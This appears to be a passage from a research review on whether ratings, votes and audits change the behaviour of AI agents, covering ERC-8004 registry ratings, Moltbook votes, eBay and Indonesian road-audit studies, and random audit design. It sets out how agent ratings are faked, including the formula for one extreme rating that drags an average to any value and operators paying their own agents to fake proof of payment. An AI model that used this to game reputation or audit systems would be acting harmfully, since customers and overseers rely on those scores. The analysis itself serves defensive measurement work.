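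A score should also withstand a few dishonest reviewers. The registry accepts numbers as large as 10³⁸, positive or negative, so one reviewer can move an average anywhere. If an agent has n ratings that average m, a single rating of

(n + 1)τ − nm

moves the average to τ. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings and an average of 99.9, and one rating of about −155,000 would reduce that average to zero. A cap of 100 on ratings would prevent this, but an attacker could still send many high ratings. An agent with ten ratings that average 80 needs ten perfect ones to reach 90. Most agents have so few ratings that they would need far fewer, and the median agent on each blockchain would need only one.

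The researchers recommend using a median or a trimmed average instead. To control a median, an attacker has to write about half of an agent's ratings. This might help on Ethereum, but flagged reviewers already write more than 90% of the ratings on BSC and Base.

Ratings should reflect real transactions, but at least 98.7% of those on each blockchain came with no evidence of a payment or a task. On Base, only 6.2% of reviewers made any payment of the type used by x402, the payment protocol for agents, during the study. Ratings that claimed proof of payment were no more reliable, because the registry doesn't check those claims. Flagged reviewers wrote 92.6% of such ratings on Base, and the same share of ratings with no evidence.

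The last condition is that manipulating a score should cost more than it can bring in. On Base, the median agent with traceable income had received $0.70 in payments, 259 times the cost of a rating. Ratings are therefore cheap, but this doesn't show that faking them is profitable, because a fake rating earns money only if it attracts customers.

### Do payments follow scores?

*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* doesn't test whether better scores cause agents to receive more payments, and leaves the question to later research.

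Payments are hard to match to agents, which would make testing difficult. Several agents can share one account, and some customers pay into escrow, an account that holds the money until the work is done. Of the 669 Base ratings that identified a specific x402 payment, 668 pointed to the same escrow account. That account paid providers at addresses that no agent had registered for payments.

The fake ratings might provide a test of whether ratings affect payments. If the operator with 80 accounts ignored quality when choosing which agents to rate, the agents it rated should otherwise resemble those it didn't rate. A researcher could compare the payments each group received afterwards, at least for agents that didn't share an account.

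*Anduin* studies 66 million x402 payments made between March and August 2026, without using these ratings. It rates a provider for a particular buyer by looking at where else the other customers of that buyer's current providers spend money. In the most accurate version, the top-ranked provider was the next new one the buyer chose for 23.6% of buyers, compared with 3.7% when providers were ranked by number of customers.

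The buyers never saw these ratings, so the ratings predicted their choices but could not have influenced them. The prediction may work because buyers with similar needs use similar providers, or because one company runs several of the buying accounts. A payment also doesn't show that the buyer was satisfied.

*Anduin* also shows that requiring proof of payment with each rating isn't enough, because anyone who runs an agent can pay it from another account and get the money back, minus a small fee. Under *Anduin*'s method, fake customers count only if they also spend money with providers that the targeted buyer already uses. In simulated attacks, manipulating the ratings this way cost about 20% of what the targeted buyers had spent.

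No study appears to have tracked agents in an agent job market after a penalty, although the data to do so exist. The Agent Commerce Protocol, a system for hiring agents, has an escrow account on Base that publicly records who hired whom, the budget, and whether the account paid the provider or refunded the client. A refund costs the provider money, so a researcher could compare a provider's jobs and refunds before and after its first refund. The researcher would have to separate refunds for bad work from those issued only because a job expired.

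### Votes on a network of agents

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, lets them upvote or downvote posts and comments. A downvote is in principle a penalty, but agents rarely use it. *Form Without Function* (2026) counts 3.2 million upvotes and 19,340 downvotes on 1.3 million posts. The 6.7 million comments received 1,084 downvotes, or about one for every 6,200 comments. Downvotes usually make up 10% to 20% of votes on Reddit, the human network that Moltbook resembles.

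Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, tested whether votes influence what an agent posts next. They split each agent's posts into consecutive groups, for example of ten, and picked out the three posts in each group with the highest net votes and the three with the lowest. If agents learned from votes, posts in the next group should become more like the popular posts and less like the unpopular ones.

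Posts can drift for other reasons, so the researchers shuffled the votes within each group and repeated the calculation. Real and shuffled votes gave almost the same results for both the meaning and the wording of the posts.

The test may have had little to detect, because more than half of all Moltbook posts have no upvotes and almost none have downvotes. In many groups the best and worst posts must have had nearly the same score, so the test mostly compares posts that got a little attention with posts that got none. It also doesn't measure whether agents broke fewer rules. An agent that cared about quality might be right to ignore the votes, since Chard and colleagues found that upvotes barely correlated with their own ratings of comments.

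*MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reaches the opposite conclusion, that agents respond strongly to rewards, using a month of data on 148,000 agents. Its evidence is that agents with a lot of karma tend to post more after their most popular post than before it. About 60% of posts by the agents with the most karma came after their most popular post, compared with about 35% for agents in the middle of the ranking.

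This measure doesn't account for how long an agent was posting before and after its most popular post. An agent that posts once a day for 30 days and has its most popular post on day 10 makes two thirds of its posts afterwards, although its pace never changes. If popular posts came at random points, the average would be about 50%. It could reach 60% simply because the most successful agents had their most popular posts early.

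Feng and colleagues also compared each agent's posts with its description of itself. For 71% of the 9,214 agents examined, posts resembled the description less after the agent's most popular post than before it. But in the same data, agents drifted away from their descriptions during their first week anyway.

A craze for trading tokens is another possible cause. It produced 57% of the posts in the data, including more than 356,000 on 9 February. An agent that joined the craze after its most popular post would seem to drift away from its description. Shuffling the votes, as Li and colleagues did, would have helped separate the effect of popularity from these other changes.

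Agents objected to the token posts. Of the 886 posts in other communities that discussed them, 305 were complaints, some from communities that the token posts hadn't reached. Feng and colleagues don't report whether the agents that wrote the token posts posted fewer of them afterwards.

Even a clear change in behavior after a complaint would be hard to interpret, because outsiders can't see the instructions that configure Moltbook's agents. *Behind the Prompt* (2026) points out this limit. If an agent stops posting spam, it may have responded to the complaint, or its operator may have rewritten its instructions. Feng and colleagues cite research that traced many of the network's viral episodes to people.

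### Promises and measured effects

Operators and designers often describe safeguards without measuring what they achieve. The ERC-8004 specification, for example, warns that a plain average of reviewers' scores can be manipulated, and leaves it to other services to work out which reviewers are reliable. According to *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, that layer of services doesn't exist yet, although one service, Helixa, calculates its own scores for agents on Base.

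*When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) looked for safeguards in 63 public documents about agent systems, 46 of them research papers. Activity records were clearly described in 37 documents, but a reviewer independent of the agent in only four, a way to recover from a bad action in two, and a way for people to contest an action in one. Shi and DiFranzo chose documents with a lot of technical detail, so the counts don't represent agent systems in general. The systems may also have safeguards that the documents don't mention, and some of the documented safeguards may not work.

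### What ratings and audits did to people

Economists have studied how people respond to penalties for much longer. In *The Dynamics of Seller Reputation*, Cabral and Hortaçsu (2010) reconstructed the histories of eBay sellers. After a seller's first negative rating, weekly sales growth fell from 5% to −8%. Later negative ratings arrived 25% faster than the first and had much less effect on sales. Sellers with worse reputations were more likely to leave, and sellers received more negative ratings than usual just before leaving.

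Buyers therefore moved away from these sellers, but there is no sign that the sellers became more careful. Some may have stopped trying after losing a perfect record. Buyers may also have become more willing to complain about a seller who already had a complaint. The rise in negative ratings before exit is consistent with sellers deciding to leave and no longer protecting their accounts, though sellers in difficulty might show the same pattern.

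Audits had a clearer effect on conduct in *Monitoring Corruption* (Olken, 2007), a field experiment on just over 600 village road projects in Indonesia. Before construction started, officials in some villages learned that government auditors would definitely examine their project. Elsewhere, the chance of an audit was about 4%. Engineers then dug samples from the finished roads and estimated what the roads should have cost. Guaranteeing an audit reduced missing spending from about 28% of the total to 19%.

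A large share of the money still disappeared when an audit was certain. Officials in the audited villages also gave their relatives more project jobs, which may have been a safer way to profit.

Written complaints can matter more than scores when a trusted seller starts cheating. *Governing the Agora* (Macanovic, Przepiorka and Buskens, 2026) studied human traders in two online markets for illegal goods. When traders suspected a reputable seller of fraud, forum discussions between traders and administrators resolved the problem faster than the reputation system did. Part of the reason may be that a few low ratings barely change an average built from many high ones, while a written complaint can immediately explain what went wrong. For example, ten honest ratings of zero would lower the average of the most-rated agent on ERC-8004 only from 99.9 to 99.3.

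The shift of buyers away from badly rated sellers could carry over to AI agents most easily, because it doesn't depend on how the seller reacts. But buyers must read the ratings, and the ERC-8004 data don't show that they do. Sellers' exit may follow a different pattern, because an operator that can easily replace an account with a ruined reputation has less reason to rebuild that reputation or to leave the platform for good.

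Olken's result probably applies more to operators than to the agents they run, because an operator, like a village official, can remember the warning of an audit for months and worry about being caught. But no village audit could change behavior as widely or as quickly as a single repair that updates thousands of copies of an agent overnight.

### Why flagged agents seem to improve

Suppose an agent does 20 tasks a week and has a 20% chance of failing each one. It fails four in an average week, but in about 9% of weeks it fails seven or more by chance. If the platform penalises it after those weeks, its failure rate averages about 38% in the penalised weeks and 20% in the weeks that follow. The penalty seems to have cut failures almost in half, although the agent hasn't changed.

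This is regression to the mean, which appears whenever a platform selects agents because of an unusually bad result and then measures them again. With 100 identical agents of this kind, the platform would penalise about nine each week and see almost all of them improve.

The average fault rate among penalised agents can also fall because the worst of them leave the platform, even if the rest work exactly as before.

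More auditing can increase the number of known faults even when agents are failing less often. Suppose agents do 1,000 tasks a month and fail 20% of them. Auditors who check 100 tasks and recognise every fault will find about 20. If the platform then checks 500 tasks and the true fault rate falls to 10%, the auditors will find about 50, although the total number of faults has fallen from 200 to 100.

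A platform can compare fault rates over time by dividing the faults found by the number of tasks checked, but only if it picks the tasks in the same way each time. If it starts by checking tasks at random and later concentrates on suspicious ones, the rate can rise even if the agents have improved. A platform can avoid this error by keeping a fixed random sample for measurement and doing its targeted checks separately.

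The effect of a penalty is harder to isolate when operators also switch to a new model. Suppose penalised agents' fault rate falls from 30% to 18% in the month of the switch, while the rate for agents that made the same switch without a penalty falls from 20% to 11%. The penalised agents' rate fell by more percentage points (12 against 9), which suggests that the penalty helped a little, but by a smaller proportion (40% against 45%), which suggests that it didn't help at all. The data don't show which comparison is right, because the two groups started from different fault rates.

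A penalty may also cause an upgrade. If an operator switches to a better model because its agent lost work, subtracting the improvement would hide what the penalty achieved. To distinguish these upgrades from those made for other reasons, a researcher needs to know when each operator changed its model or instructions and, ideally, why.

### How random audits help

A platform can avoid most of these problems by randomly choosing which operators to audit. Suppose it picks 100 of its 200 operators this way and audits their agents. The audited and unaudited groups will then both contain agents that have just had a bad week, and operators in both will switch to new models at about the same rate unless the audits themselves prompt them to. Any later difference between the groups that is too large to be chance is an effect of the audits.

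The comparison with the unaudited group has to include every operator that the platform drew for audit. Including only those whose agents were penalised would again select agents that had done badly. The comparison also has to at least count the operators that leave, so that their departure isn't mistaken for better work.

The platform also has to measure both groups the same way. Olken's engineers examined roads both in villages that were certain to be audited and in villages that weren't, so their estimates of missing money didn't depend on what the auditors found. A platform could similarly check a random sample of tasks from both groups, using reviewers who don't know which operators it has audited.

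The platform would need to check about 900 tasks in each group for such a test to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the fault rate from 20% to 15%, at the usual standard of statistical significance. This assumes that tasks fail independently. If one faulty instruction makes an agent fail many tasks in the same way, the platform needs more tasks and, above all, more operators.

Randomly selecting operators for audit is better than randomly selecting individual agents, because an operator that finds a fault in one audited agent may correct all its other agents too. If some of those are in the unaudited group, both groups improve and the audit appears to have had less effect than it did.

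### When tasks move between agents

Random audits are a less accurate way to measure the effect of auditing when audited and unaudited agents compete for the same customers. Suppose each group handles 500 tasks a week, and the published audit results lead customers to move 50 tasks from audited agents to unaudited ones. The audited group now handles 450 tasks and the unaudited group 550, a difference of 100 even though only 50 tasks moved.

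Fault rates can mislead as well. If the extra work overloads the unaudited agents and raises their fault rate from 20% to 24%, the audited agents will look four percentage points better, even if they still fail 20% of the time. The audits would seem to have helped, although the platform's overall fault rate had risen to about 22%.

Olken limited this kind of problem by randomly selecting whole subdistricts, so that neighbouring villages in the study either all faced a certain audit or none did. A platform could also randomly select whole categories of work, as long as few customers or agents move between them. It would need many categories, because with only four or five, an unrelated event in one could easily decide the result.

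Alternatively, the platform could assign a small share of tasks at random, regardless of score, without telling the agents which tasks these are. Within that sample, every agent would receive a similar mix of easy and hard tasks. A change in an agent's fault rate on those tasks would point to a response, a repair or a heavier workload, while changes in who gets the remaining tasks would show reallocation.

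Random assignment sends some work to weaker agents, but it need not add many failures. If agents chosen by score fail 16% of their tasks and agents chosen at random fail 25%, assigning 5% of tasks at random would raise the platform's failure rate from 16% to 16.45%.
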